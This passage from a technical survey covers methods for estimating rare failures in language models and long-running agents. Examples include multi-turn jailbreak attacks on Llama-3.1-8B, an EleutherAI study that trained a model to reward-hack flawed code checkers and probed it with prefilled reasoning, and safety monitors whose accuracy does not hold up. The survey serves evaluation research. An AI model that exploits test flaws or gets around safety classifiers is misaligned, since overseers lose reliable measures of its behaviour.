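*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* moves the splitting inside the network. It uses Wu and Hilton's setting, in which the inputs are random and the failure is that a particular token $t$ gets the highest logit. The activation $a$ at the last layer determines all the logits, so the failure corresponds to a region of activation space:

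$$z_t(a) > \max_{i \neq t} z_i(a).$$

Activations are lists of continuous numbers, so an algorithm can change them slightly, as Webb and colleagues did with images. The method, GA-AMLS, begins by fitting a probability distribution $g$ to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. It then applies adaptive splitting to a population of activations, discarding the lowest-scoring ones at each level and copying the rest. To make the copies differ, it proposes the move

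$$a' = a + \epsilon\,\nabla \ln g(a) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The gradient term pulls the activation towards values that are common under $g$, and a Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects the move.

GA-AMLS avoids having to find an actual text that causes a one-in-a-billion output. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often finds no such text for the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. GA-AMLS also does not need the probability of an input or gradients through the whole network.

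However, the method estimates the failure probability under the fitted distribution $g$. If $g$ has the wrong tail, the estimate is biased no matter how many activations the algorithm uses. The traffic models used in driving tests had the same weakness. A failing activation also might not correspond to any possible input, so the method doesn't give a developer a failing prompt to study.

The experiments used models with one, two and four layers and probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The main comparison was with quadratic logit decomposition, the extrapolation method that splits each activation into a part that affects token $t$ and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent, recombines those of $n$ activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, and tends to overestimate rare probabilities. When the error measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally,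 GA-AMLS was more accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could score better. The same paper proposes a scoring rule that makes this choice of penalties explicit.

The final activation determines only the next token. Extending GA-AMLS to a whole response would require a distribution over sequences of activations, with each token affecting the next, and nobody has yet shown this can work.

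### Learning the distance to failure from examples

SCARCE, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses labelled examples to build a score for failures that have no natural measure of closeness. An encoder turns each example into a vector, and a formula called a ruler measures how close that vector is to those of known failures. Subset simulation uses the ruler as its score and keeps the top tenth of examples at each level. One ruler measures distance to the centre of the failures, adjusted for their spread. Another measures position along the direction in which the examples vary most.

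Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using randomly altered images. They used 50 images to choose the best rulers and 100 others for the test. On average, direct sampling found that 0.403% of the altered images changed the network's answer. The five chosen rulers gave between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96%. They report that SCARCE reduced the average error by a factor of 400 to 500. They attribute the standard method's error to a poorly set threshold, so the gap may reflect that threshold as much as any benefit of learned scores. Direct sampling can also measure an average rate of 0.4% fairly easily.

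The second test involved jailbreaks. A language model played an attacker who spent 20 turns rewriting each request to get Llama-3.1-8B to comply, and a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the response at every turn. Wang and colleagues assumed that a share $\eta$ of users behaves like this attacker and that the others contribute almost nothing:

$$P(\text{jailbreak among all users}) \approx \eta \cdot P(\text{jailbreak} \mid \text{attacker}).$$

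The attacker succeeded in 5% to 25% of conversations at a given turn. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, the rate is 5 to 25 per 100,000.

The encoder was the safety classifier itself, and the rulers were computed from its hidden representations. After a correction measured on labelled data, the ruler based on the main direction of variation gave estimates within 2.6% of the reference on average. The references were uncertain by about 28%, so this result shows that SCARCE agrees with the data used to build it, but not that its estimates are within 2.6% of the truth.

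Most of the rarity in this test came from multiplying by $\eta$. Under the assumed formula, a tester could estimate the overall rate without splitting, by measuring the success rate in attacked conversations and multiplying it by $\eta$. For example, 2,000 attacked conversations with a success rate of 5% would contain about 100 jailbreaks, for a relative error of about 10%. Wang and colleagues calculated their reference rates in the same way. Splitting would be more useful if ordinary users also caused rare jailbreaks, but the formula treats these as negligible.

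They also prove that if the estimate at each level isn't too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the quantity it is estimating, so the bound holds even if the tester stops early. The bound limits only overestimates, whereas splitting with a poor score usually gives estimates that are too low.

The results give some evidence about how well a learned score transfers. The score that measures distance to the centre of the failures did well on the digits but had an average error of 57% on the jailbreaks. The score that worked best on the jailbreaks had an error of about 42% on a different style of attack, which fell to 2.9% after Wang and colleagues measured the correction again on examples of that attack.

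When failures are too rare to check by direct sampling, a tester needs another way to choose between rulers. Wang and colleagues suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ruler's scores on normal examples from its scores on failures. Across six families of rulers, this divergence had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the rulers' actual errors, while five symmetric measures had correlations of 0.09 or less. With only six rulers, however, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also considered 14 candidate measures, which makes it more likely that one would do well by chance. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

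## Long agent runs: what the estimators need and where they break

An agent run that lasts hours meets only one of the conditions that helped with vehicles. Anyone with the model's token probabilities can compute the run's weight, because the environment's probabilities cancel. But the run may contain hundreds of decisions and can cost dollars, and its danger has no physical measure like the gap between two cars.

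Searches of arXiv found no test of importance sampling or splitting on an agent that uses tools over many steps. Yang and colleagues generated at most 50 tokens per run, Liu and colleagues applied their weighted ensemble to story continuations and answers to harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues studied jailbreak conversations without tools. Arguments for or against using these estimators on long runs therefore rely on arithmetic and on experiments with parts of the problem, such as restoring an agent's files or predicting its failure.

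### Importance weights over a long run

The number of runs that importance sampling needs grows roughly as $e^D$, where $D$ is the divergence of natural failures from the proposal. For text, $D$ is a sum with one term per token:

$$D = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell.$$

Each $d_\ell$ measures how far the proposal's next-token probabilities are from those of the ideal proposal, averaged over natural failures. It is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An average of 0.01 nats per token is a small error. If the ideal proposal gave two tokens 50% each, a proposal that gave them 57% and 43% would be off by 0.01 nats.

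Over 2,000 tokens, however, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats, which requires about $e^{20}$, or 485 million, runs. Direct sampling has a $D$ of 13.8 for a one-in-a-million failure, so this proposal becomes worse after about 1,380 tokens. The weights also become uneven. If the errors at different tokens are independent, the log-weights of natural failures have a standard deviation of about 6.3, so one natural failure can easily have 500 times the weight of another.

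Agents write far more than 2,000 tokens. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports totals that work out to 53 to 148 steps per attempt, depending on the model, on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. If an agent wrote 200 tokens per step, a 100-step run would have 20,000 tokens, and an error of 0.01 nats per token would raise the required number of runs to about $10^{87}$. For 1,000 runs to be enough, the average error would have to be below 0.00035 nats per token. In the two-token example, that means probabilities of 51.3% and 48.7%.

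Only the tokens the agent writes count towards this total. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer fixed input adds no factors to the weight, and neither do the web pages and files the agent reads during the run. Hidden reasoning does count, and it makes up much of the output in many current models.

The available measurements cover much shorter texts. For single tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, Yang and colleagues' retrained proposals needed about 350 runs for outputs of 10 tokens, 255 for 30 tokens and 1,100 for 50 tokens. They describe this performance as stable and suggest that the penalty they apply at every token may explain it. But at 50 tokens, an error of 0.01 nats per token would multiply the number of runs by only 1.6, so these tests can't show what would happen at 20,000 tokens.

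### Altering a few decisive steps

The ideal proposal differs very little from the target model at most tokens. For a one-in-a-million failure, its total divergence from the target is 13.8 nats, however long the run is. A tester can therefore use the unaltered model for most of the run, where every ratio is exactly 1, and an altered model at a few decisive steps. The driving studies similarly altered one car at selected moments.

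Suppose an agent fails only if it makes a bad choice at each of three recognisable points, and each bad choice has an independent probability of 1 in 100. The failure rate is then one in a million. If the proposal raises each probability to 50%, one run in eight fails and each failure has a weight of 8 in a million. Estimating the failure rate with a 10% error then takes 700 runs. If the tester also altered 50 harmless decisions, and each alteration made the average squared weight 10% larger, the same accuracy would take about 94,000 runs.

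The rule for switching to the altered model can use only the history up to that point, because choosing the steps after the run had finished would make the weights wrong. The tester therefore needs to know in advance what a decisive step looks like, but current evidence suggests that decisive steps are hard to identify even afterwards. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, had four AI judges mark where runs of two coding agents went wrong. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs of one agent and in all 10 successful runs of the other.

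Some failures may have no decisive step. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks involving tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. Each model attempted each task three times, and Lee compared its successful and failed runs on the same task. Lee defined the usual path for a task as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. To measure how closely a run kept to this path, Lee divided the number of tools in both the run and the path by the number in either.

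Successful runs stayed closer to the usual path, but the difference was undetectable 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through and only just detectable at 75%. A tool call off the usual path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, against a base rate of 18.1%. This looks like gradual drift, and a proposal distribution could make it more common only by altering many steps slightly.

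These were ordinary failures to complete a task. A dangerous act such as deleting a database depends on a particular command, so the last decisive step is easy to recognise, but the earlier steps that made it possible for the agent to issue that command may not be.

### Copying a run with its environment

Splitting avoids the multiplying weights of importance sampling, because every copy runs the original model. But the tester must be able to copy everything the agent's next steps depend on. That includes the conversation, which is only text, but also any files the agent has edited, packages it has installed, programs it has started and records it has changed on remote services. If a copy keeps the old conversation but starts with fresh files, the agent will look for work that isn't there.

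SPROUT, a system built to train coding agents, runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine. After every turn, it saves the agent's context and any changes to the disk, so it can start several isolated copies from any turn. Storing only the changes makes it practical to save every turn. SPROUT doesn't save the contents of memory, so it requires each command to finish before the turn ends and forbids background processes. This rules out tasks where the agent needs to leave a server or a long computation running between turns.

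Other systems remove some of these limits:

- *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves running processes. It does so while the agent is waiting for the model's next response, which hides the delay. It can start many copies from one saved state, and restoring a state that is still in memory takes milliseconds.
- *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) deals with interactive tools such as debuggers and chip-design software. Restoring these from saved files means relaunching the tool from scratch, which makes agents explore fewer alternatives or costs a lot of time and memory. The paper proposes copying the live session instead.
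- *Planarian* (2026) saves remote state along with local state, at a boundary between tool calls, and lets the original run continue independently of its copies.

Testers cannot copy a real customer or a website that someone else runs, so they have to use simulators instead, and the estimate is then for the simulated world. Connecting all the copies of a run to one live account would be worse, because an action by one copy would change what the others encounter. This could bias the result, since the estimator treats the copies as separate samples. A similar problem arises if a login expires or a deadline passes while a saved run is waiting to resume.

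Saving state between turns is enough for a weighted ensemble, which pauses all walkers at set times anyway. In adaptive splitting, the score would then change only once per turn, so walkers would often have tied scores.

### Copies that go different ways

Copying a run is useful only if the copies can have different outcomes. Suppose one run in ten gets from each level to the next, but all copies of a saved state end the same way. Of 500 runs, 50 reach the first level. The algorithm makes ten copies of each, but only the copies of about five states reach the second level, and usually none reach the fourth. The result is no better than direct sampling with 500 runs.

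If the model always picks its most probable token and the environment responds to each copy in the same way, the copies all continue identically. Sampling tokens at random with a fresh seed for each copy allows them to differ, but their shared history may still determine the outcome.

The SPROUT experiments give some idea of how strong this effect can be. The published percentages for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, imply that its first attempt failed on 65 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. Three more attempts from scratch solved 29 of these. Restarting failed attempts from saved intermediate states, without any hint about what to do differently, solved about eight of the tasks in 183 restarts, even though the model had picked the restart points after reading the test results. When the model also wrote the first move of each new attempt, the restarts solved 49 tasks.

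Restarting midway was therefore much less likely to change the outcome than starting again. Either the agents mostly repeated their earlier reasoning, or the mistakes were already in the files and the conversation. This persistence partly helps splitting, which needs copies of a dangerous state to inherit some of its danger. But it also means the tester should save states early enough that the copies can still end differently, and let them run long enough to diverge before selecting among them again.

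### Scores for unfinished runs

The ideal score is the eventual-failure probability $h$, which for an agent depends on the whole conversation and environment. Shen, Tang and colleagues rebuilt intermediate states of 107 failed runs by two coding agents, restarted the agents from those states and estimated the probability of success from each step. If failure means leaving the task unsolved, this probability is $1-h$.

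Restarts work well when $h$ is large. If $h$ is 10%, 100 restarts estimate it with a relative error of 30%. If $h$ is one in 10,000, 100 restarts have about a 1% chance of producing even one failure. Restarts could therefore check a score in states close to failure, but not near the start of a run, where splitting makes its first selections.

Learned predictors need less computation. The usual measure of their accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from partial runs of web agents, using signs such as repeated actions and errors, and how consistently the agent answered when asked several times for its next move. An AI judge marked the first uncorrected error in each failed run,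 and the predictor had to distinguish that step and all later ones in the run from every other step. Across five models and two benchmarks, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.85.

As a rough calculation, suppose the scores of failing and successful runs follow normal curves with the same spread, and failures are rare. With an AUROC of 0.75, the top-scoring tenth of runs would contain about 37% of the runs that eventually fail. With 0.85, it would contain 57%. The remaining failures would come from low-scoring runs and add a lot of noise to the splitting estimate.

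Other predictors abstain until they are confident. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a predictor that, when required to be 90% confident, stopped 45% of runs early on one benchmark and 37% on another. It was right about 84% and 90% of those runs, respectively. The 84% falls short of the required confidence, but poor calibration doesn't matter for splitting, which uses only the ranking. The more serious limit is that over half of the runs ended before the predictor was confident.

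**Task difficulty and run-level failure.** A predictor can do well by recognising hard tasks. If the reference distribution covers many tasks, this helps at the start, though sampling the hard tasks more often would have the same effect. It doesn't help once splitting has to choose between runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) investigates how much of a monitor's accuracy remains when it compares runs of the same model on the same task. The paper lists earlier work that reports AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.799 for complete runs.

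This distinction may explain some findings that seem to conflict. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple linear probes on a model's hidden states can predict failure from the first round of interaction. Lee compared runs of the same model on the same task and found that the choice of first tool did not predict the outcome. Runs that began with a less common tool succeeded 51.3% of the time. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also finds little early signal in measures of uncertainty. Between the first 70% of the run and the last step, the agent's confidence rose by 15 percentage points in correct runs and fell by 6 points in incorrect ones, but by then the run is over.

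Lee's measure of drift would be a poor score for the same reason. It shows no detectable difference between successful and failed runs in the first half, and even for complete runs, the successful one stayed closer to the usual path than the average failed one in only 59.8% of cases. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor on runs from four agent benchmarks and measures how early its first alert arrives as well as how many failures it catches. Testers need to know both when choosing a score for splitting.

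**Predicting a safety violation.** Most of these predictors were built to predict task failure, but an agent can be dangerous while doing its task well. For example, an agent that exploits a loophole in its tests may look unusually efficient. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts safety violations directly. It gives each step of a run one of five risk levels, from safe to violated, based on the data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It then uses 285 runs to estimate the matrix $\mathbf{P}$ of probabilities of moving between levels in one step. The probability of a violation within $k$ steps of level $i$ is the entry of $\mathbf{P}^k$ in row $i$ and the "violated" column.

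This is a coarse version of $h$, and it shows a problem with hand-written risk levels. Higher levels did mean higher risk within each type of task, but across all tasks, runs at the "mild" level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the "critical" level. A splitting method that used the levels as its score would have copied the wrong runs. The number of steps remaining also matters, because in this model every agent commits a violation if it runs long enough.

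Dhodapkar and Pishori report that their monitor detected 94.7% of violations in 72 test runs of 2 to 25 steps, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. The type of task may account for all of the monitor's accuracy. In the full data, all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of 157 runs in the other two categories. If the test set has the same proportions, a rule that flags every communication and data-handling run would detect 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of 34 safe runs, the same rates as the monitor. The test therefore provides no evidence that the monitor can distinguish a dangerous run from a safe one of the same type.

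Violations were also common, occurring in 52% of the runs. A one-in-a-million failure would be missing from any training set of practical size, so a predictor would have to learn from milder or more common failures and generalize to the rare one.

### A cost example

Suppose that each run costs \$5 and the failure rate is one in a million. A tester divides the way to failure into six levels, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, and starts 500 walkers at each level. That is 3,000 starts, which cost at most \$15,000. If the runs that enter a level are all alike, the relative error is

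$$\sqrt{\frac{6 \times 9}{500}} \approx 33\%,$$

where 9 is $(1-0.1)/0.1$. Direct sampling would need about 9.3 million runs for the same error, at a cost of \$46 million. The real cost of splitting is lower than \$15,000, because copies start partway through. With levels at even intervals through the run, it would be under \$9,000, plus whatever it costs to save and restore the states, compute the score and develop it in the first place.

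These figures depend on a score that rises on every route to failure. Suppose there are two routes, each with a probability of one in two million, and the score rises only on the first. For example, it might rise before a delete command but not before a file is overwritten. Any failing run still gets the maximum score, so the estimate is unbiased.

The first route works as before, except that the last level has a 5% chance instead of 10%. The estimates average one in two million, with a relative error of about 36%. On the second route, an ordinary run fails without warning, and the 3,000 starts have at most a 0.15% chance of including such a failure. More than 99.8% of exercises therefore measure only the first route, and their estimates are near half the true rate. Only one or two in a hundred of these estimates would reach the true rate by chance.

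The estimator makes up the difference with very rare, very large overestimates. About once in 4,000 exercises, one of the first 500 runs fails by the second route. That run represents 1/500 of the total probability, so the estimate jumps to about 0.2%, or 2,000 times the true rate. In the other exercises, the estimates are consistently about half the true rate, so the estimator looks biased. Adding walkers reduces the scatter around this wrong value long before it makes the second route likely to appear.

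An estimate of half the true rate might be accurate enough for some decisions. But if the missing route had 99% of the probability, most estimates would be too low by a factor of 100.

### Starting from a planted state

A much cheaper experiment is to write the dangerous situation by hand, for example by giving the agent a history in which it has already failed several times, and see what it does next. As with any hand-built state, this measures only the second factor in the formula for the overall rate:

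$$p = \sum_{s} P(\text{the run reaches } s) \times P(\text{failure} \mid s),$$

where the sum covers a set of states of which every failing run passes through exactly one.

Even without the first factor, the experiment can show which states are most dangerous, or whether a change to the model makes it safer in a given state. Combined with logs of ordinary runs, it can also bound the risk from one route. If an agent fails from a planted state 1% of the time, and none of 10,000 ordinary runs reached a state like it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the chance of reaching such a state, and so 3 in a million on the risk from that route. This assumes that the planted state is as dangerous as the natural ones it stands for. Experiments that start from states saved from the agent's own runs, as in SPROUT, don't need this assumption.

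If the planted history consists only of text that the model could have written, its probability can be computed. EleutherAI, a research organisation, used this to study reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of solving the problem. The study used programming problems whose automatic checkers had deliberate flaws. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model, to exploit some kinds of flaw, and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. They then tried to estimate how often each checkpoint would exploit other kinds of flaw.

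They generated the histories with a donor model, a separate copy that they had trained on exploits without any reasoning. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the donor to reason about a problem, and keep the first few words of its reasoning.
2. Give these words to the model under test as the beginning of its own reasoning, a technique called prefilling.
3. Let the model finish, and record whether its solution exploits the flaw.
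4. Multiply each success by the importance weight of the prefilled words, and average the results.

This is importance sampling in which the proposal generates only the opening. The researchers also tried reasoning from a trained copy of a different model, Qwen 3 8B, and reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. The table shows results for the first checkpoint. The log-probabilities are averages under the model being tested.

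| Source of the opening | Log-probability, 5 words | Exploit rate, 5 words | Log-probability, 100 words | Exploit rate, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Donor from Qwen 3 8B | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

The five-word openings from the two donors led to exploits almost equally often, but the gap in log-probability means that the model is typically almost three trillion times less likely to write the Qwen donor's openings itself than the same-model donor's. A tester who measured only the exploit rate after each opening would miss this difference. Longer openings from the same-model donor led to exploits more often but were much less probable.

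To check the estimates, the researchers also ran each checkpoint on the problems without prefilling, with 64 runs per problem for the first five checkpoints in the table.

| Checkpoint | Estimate from prefills | Rate without prefills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 5 in 100,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| 25 | 3.1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
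| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates are between 60 and 100,000 times too low. The reference rate at checkpoint 1 comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is much smaller than the error. The later checkpoints have estimates above 100%, which is possible because the weights don't have to average exactly one in a finite sample.

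The early estimates were too low because the donor's openings usually began with deliberate talk of exploiting the flaw, whereas the model seems to have written most early exploits by accident after ordinary reasoning. The researchers searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no such words. At checkpoint 44, this was true of only 16.7% of 192 exploits, and in a typical case the first such word came 41% of the way through the reasoning.

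For an agent, the prefilled history would also contain replies from tools and users. The probabilities of these replies are unknown, and they cancel out of the importance weight only if the proposal produced the history by running in the same environment. A tester who writes the replies by hand therefore can't compute the weight.

The prefill estimates were better at showing a trend. EleutherAI used how fast they rose over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. The predictions ranked all six kinds that did above the ten control cases, for an AUROC of 1.00. However, most of the controls came from models trained on data without exploits, which made the task easy. EleutherAI considers the result promising but inconclusive.

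## How to tell whether an estimate can be trusted

The exploits EleutherAI studied were common enough to count directly, and the counts showed that its early prefill estimates were up to 100,000 times too low. When a failure is one in a million, testers usually have no such count and must judge the estimate by other signs.

### What each kind of error looks like

| What went wrong | What the tester sees | What can expose it |
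|---|---|---|
| No sampled run failed | An estimate of zero | The zero itself, if the tester keeps it |
| A few runs carry most of the weight | Repeated estimates that disagree | More repeats, or the effective sample size among failures |
| The sampler missed a way of failing | Repeats that agree and a healthy effective sample size, but an estimate that is too low | A failure found by other means, or a second method |
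| The judge flagged harmless runs | No warning sign, but an estimate that is too high | People who review the flagged runs |

An estimate of zero from an altered model gives no upper bound on the failure rate, because the altered model may avoid failures that the target model would produce. If $n$ ordinary runs produce no failures, the rule of three gives a bound of $3/n$. With a defensive mixture in which a tenth of the $n$ runs are ordinary, the bound is $30/n$. A splitting run that dies out also gives a rough bound. If the estimated chance of reaching level three is one in 1,000 and none of 500 copies gets any further, the failure rate is probably below $0.001 \times 3/500$, or 6 in a million. This bound ignores failures that skip the levels and treats copies with the same ancestor as independent.

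When a few runs carry most of the weight, repeating the estimate with new runs usually shows it. Suppose a tester gives the toy agent a 50% slip rate and draws batches of only 100 runs. Nearly all of the true probability, 1.37 in a million, comes from runs with exactly five slips, and a batch contains 1.5 of these on average. About 23% of batches contain none and give an estimate of roughly 0.03 in a million. Another 34% contain one and give 0.9 in a million, and 25% contain two and give 1.8 in a million. If the tester draws ten batches, there is a 92% chance that at least one gives an estimate 40 times too low.

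Repeated estimates must be independent from the start, including any training. Yang and colleagues draw many estimates from each trained proposal, so the spread of those estimates measures only the variation in the final sampling. If the training missed some way of failing, all of those estimates will miss it too. Retraining from a new random seed, preferably with a different surrogate, tests the training as well. In splitting, the walkers in one population share ancestors, so each repeat needs a separate population.

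The hardest error to detect is a way of failing that the sample missed, because neither the effective sample size nor the error bar reveals it. Logs of ordinary runs can help. If they contain a failure, the tester can run it through both models and compute its importance weight. If that weight is more than $n$ times the estimate, where $n$ is the number of sampled runs, one such run in the sample would have more than doubled the estimate. For example, if 1,000 runs gave an estimate of one in a million and the logged failure has a weight of 0.02, that run alone would have added 20 in a million. A failure found by a red team is weaker evidence, because the model might almost never produce it unprompted.

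Ordinary runs also test the estimate as a whole. If the estimate is one in a billion and a failure appears among the first 10,000 ordinary runs, the estimate is almost certainly too low.

### Events with known probabilities

Testers can check a method on failures common enough to count directly. With a million ordinary runs, they can measure a one-in-10,000 failure rate to within about 10% and compare the method's estimate with it. Using the same method for a one-in-10-million failure then assumes that its errors don't grow as failures get rarer. Testers can partly check this by comparing the errors at several levels of rarity, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-2 and single-token events. They tested 60 events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. With 128 runs from a trained proposal, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value, and the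 error was stable across levels of rarity.

The reference rate used to check an estimate can be noisy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses reference rates that Wu and Hilton measured on about 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) inputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear about four times in that sample, so its reference rate has a relative error of nearly 50%.

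Testers can avoid this problem by building events whose probability they can calculate. The best example so far is the appearance of a chosen token. Such events need no judge, so they test only the sampling. According to Yang and colleagues, building events that are realistic, rare and verifiable is a research topic of its own.

To test an estimator on agents, one could join three unrelated short tasks into a single long run and clear the agent's context and files between them. If the agent fails each task one time in 100, it fails all three exactly one time in a million, and 10,000 ordinary runs of each task would estimate that figure to within about 17%. An estimator that can't recover it is unlikely to work on real failures. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because clearing the context prevents the build-up that creates deep states.

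### Scoring an estimator

The usual measure of accuracy is the relative mean squared error, the average of $(\hat p/p - 1)^2$ over repeated estimates $\hat p$ of the true probability $p$. An estimate of zero contributes 1 to this average, one that is ten times too high contributes 81, and one that is 100 times too high contributes 9,801. A few dozen repeats will probably miss the rare, enormous overestimates that some methods produce, so these methods look much more accurate than they are.

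Yang and colleagues therefore use the quantile log error,

$$E_{0.95} = \text{95th percentile of } \left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat p}{p}\right|.$$

A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that gives zero more than 5% of the time fails.

This score is stable because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of estimates are. A steady, moderate error also raises it only a little. A method that always misses half of the failure probability scores only 0.3, while one that misses 99% scores 2. The score still takes many repeats to measure. Yang and colleagues allowed 64,000 runs per event, which gives 500 estimates of 128 runs each but only 58 estimates of 1,100 runs. With 58 estimates, the 95th percentile falls near the third-worst.

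The Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduced in July 2026, gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty. Wu and Hilton's earlier score was infinite at zero. They got round this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers, which a tester facing a real rare failure wouldn't have. The SPB loss for an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ is

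$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

multiplied by $p^{\alpha-2}$ so that the same relative error costs about the same at every level of rarity. An optional further factor, $p^{-\gamma}$, gives more importance to the rarest events.

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both have a loss of about 3.0. At $\alpha = 2$, their losses are 1.4 and 6.7 respectively. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. An estimate of zero then has about the same loss as an estimate of $\varepsilon$ would have without the constant. For a one-in-a-billion event, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 at $\alpha = 1.5$, using the paper's $\varepsilon$ for that exponent (3.5 in a trillion).

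The SPB loss is a proper scoring rule, so the true probability always has the lowest expected loss. But no method estimates the true probability exactly, so the choice of $\alpha$ can change their ranking, as it did for quadratic logit decomposition and GA-AMLS. Researchers should choose $\alpha$ before seeing the results.

### A bound that needs no known answer

Both scores require the true probability, so they rate a method on test events and can't rate a particular estimate. The bound that Wang and colleagues prove for SCARCE applies to the estimate itself, and limits how far it can exceed the true probability. Let $\hat p_l$ be the estimated chance of reaching level $l$ from the level before, and $p_l$ the true chance given everything the algorithm has seen so far. The ratio

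$$M_l = \frac{\hat p_1 \hat p_2 \cdots \hat p_l}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_l}$$

starts at 1. If no $\hat p_l$ is too high on average, $M_l$ doesn't grow on average either. Ville's inequality then gives it at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, just as a gambler who starts with \$1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever holding \$20.

The bound gives a lower limit on the failure rate. An estimate of 2 in a million implies, with 95% confidence, a rate of at least 1 in 10 million. The inequality doesn't limit how far the true rate could be above the estimate, so it doesn't support the claim in the paper's appendix that the reported probability is a valid upper bound. A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs an upper limit.

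The assumption that no $\hat p_l$ is too high on average may also not hold exactly. At each intermediate level, the algorithm sets the threshold so that 10% of the sampled scores lie above it, and records a probability of 10%. The assumption therefore requires at least 10% of the whole distribution to lie above the threshold. Because the threshold comes from a random sample, the true share falls slightly below 10% about half the time. With 20,000 samples per level, the shortfall is typically around 2% of that 10%, which hardly matters compared with a factor of 20.

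The assumption could be violated more severely if the Markov chain moves the copies too little, because they then represent only a few ancestors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the bias isn't guaranteed. They argue that the assumption held in their experiments because the estimates closely matched the reference values, but those values were for failures common enough to check.

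### When the judge is wrong

All of these checks take the judge's verdicts as correct. Suppose that a judge flags a share $r$ of real failures (its recall) and a share $f$ of harmless runs (its false-positive rate). The reported failure rate is then

$$p_{\text{rep}} = r\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If the true failure rate is one in 100,000, and the classifier that detects failures has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the reported rate will be 10.9 in 100,000, about 11 times the true rate. Missed failures lower the reported rate by only one in a million. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the general rule that the relative error for rare categories is roughly $f/p$, where $f$ is the false-positive rate and $p$ is the true rate, so false positives matter far more than recall.

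Few judges have been tested well enough to rule this out. By the rule of three, a judge that makes no mistakes on 10,000 harmless responses could still have a false-positive rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the failure rate in the example.

Solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{rep}} - f}{r - f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates $r$ and $f$ from examples with known labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and shows that the uncorrected rate overestimates low true rates and underestimates high ones.

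For rare failures, this formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, overestimating $f$ by 10% makes the corrected failure rate negative, and underestimating it by 10% makes the corrected rate about twice the true one. To estimate the corrected rate to within 10%, the tester would need to know $f$ to within about 1%, which takes about 120 million responses known to be harmless. That is 12 times the number of runs direct sampling would need with a perfect judge.

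It is cheaper to review what the judge flagged. The precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures, and

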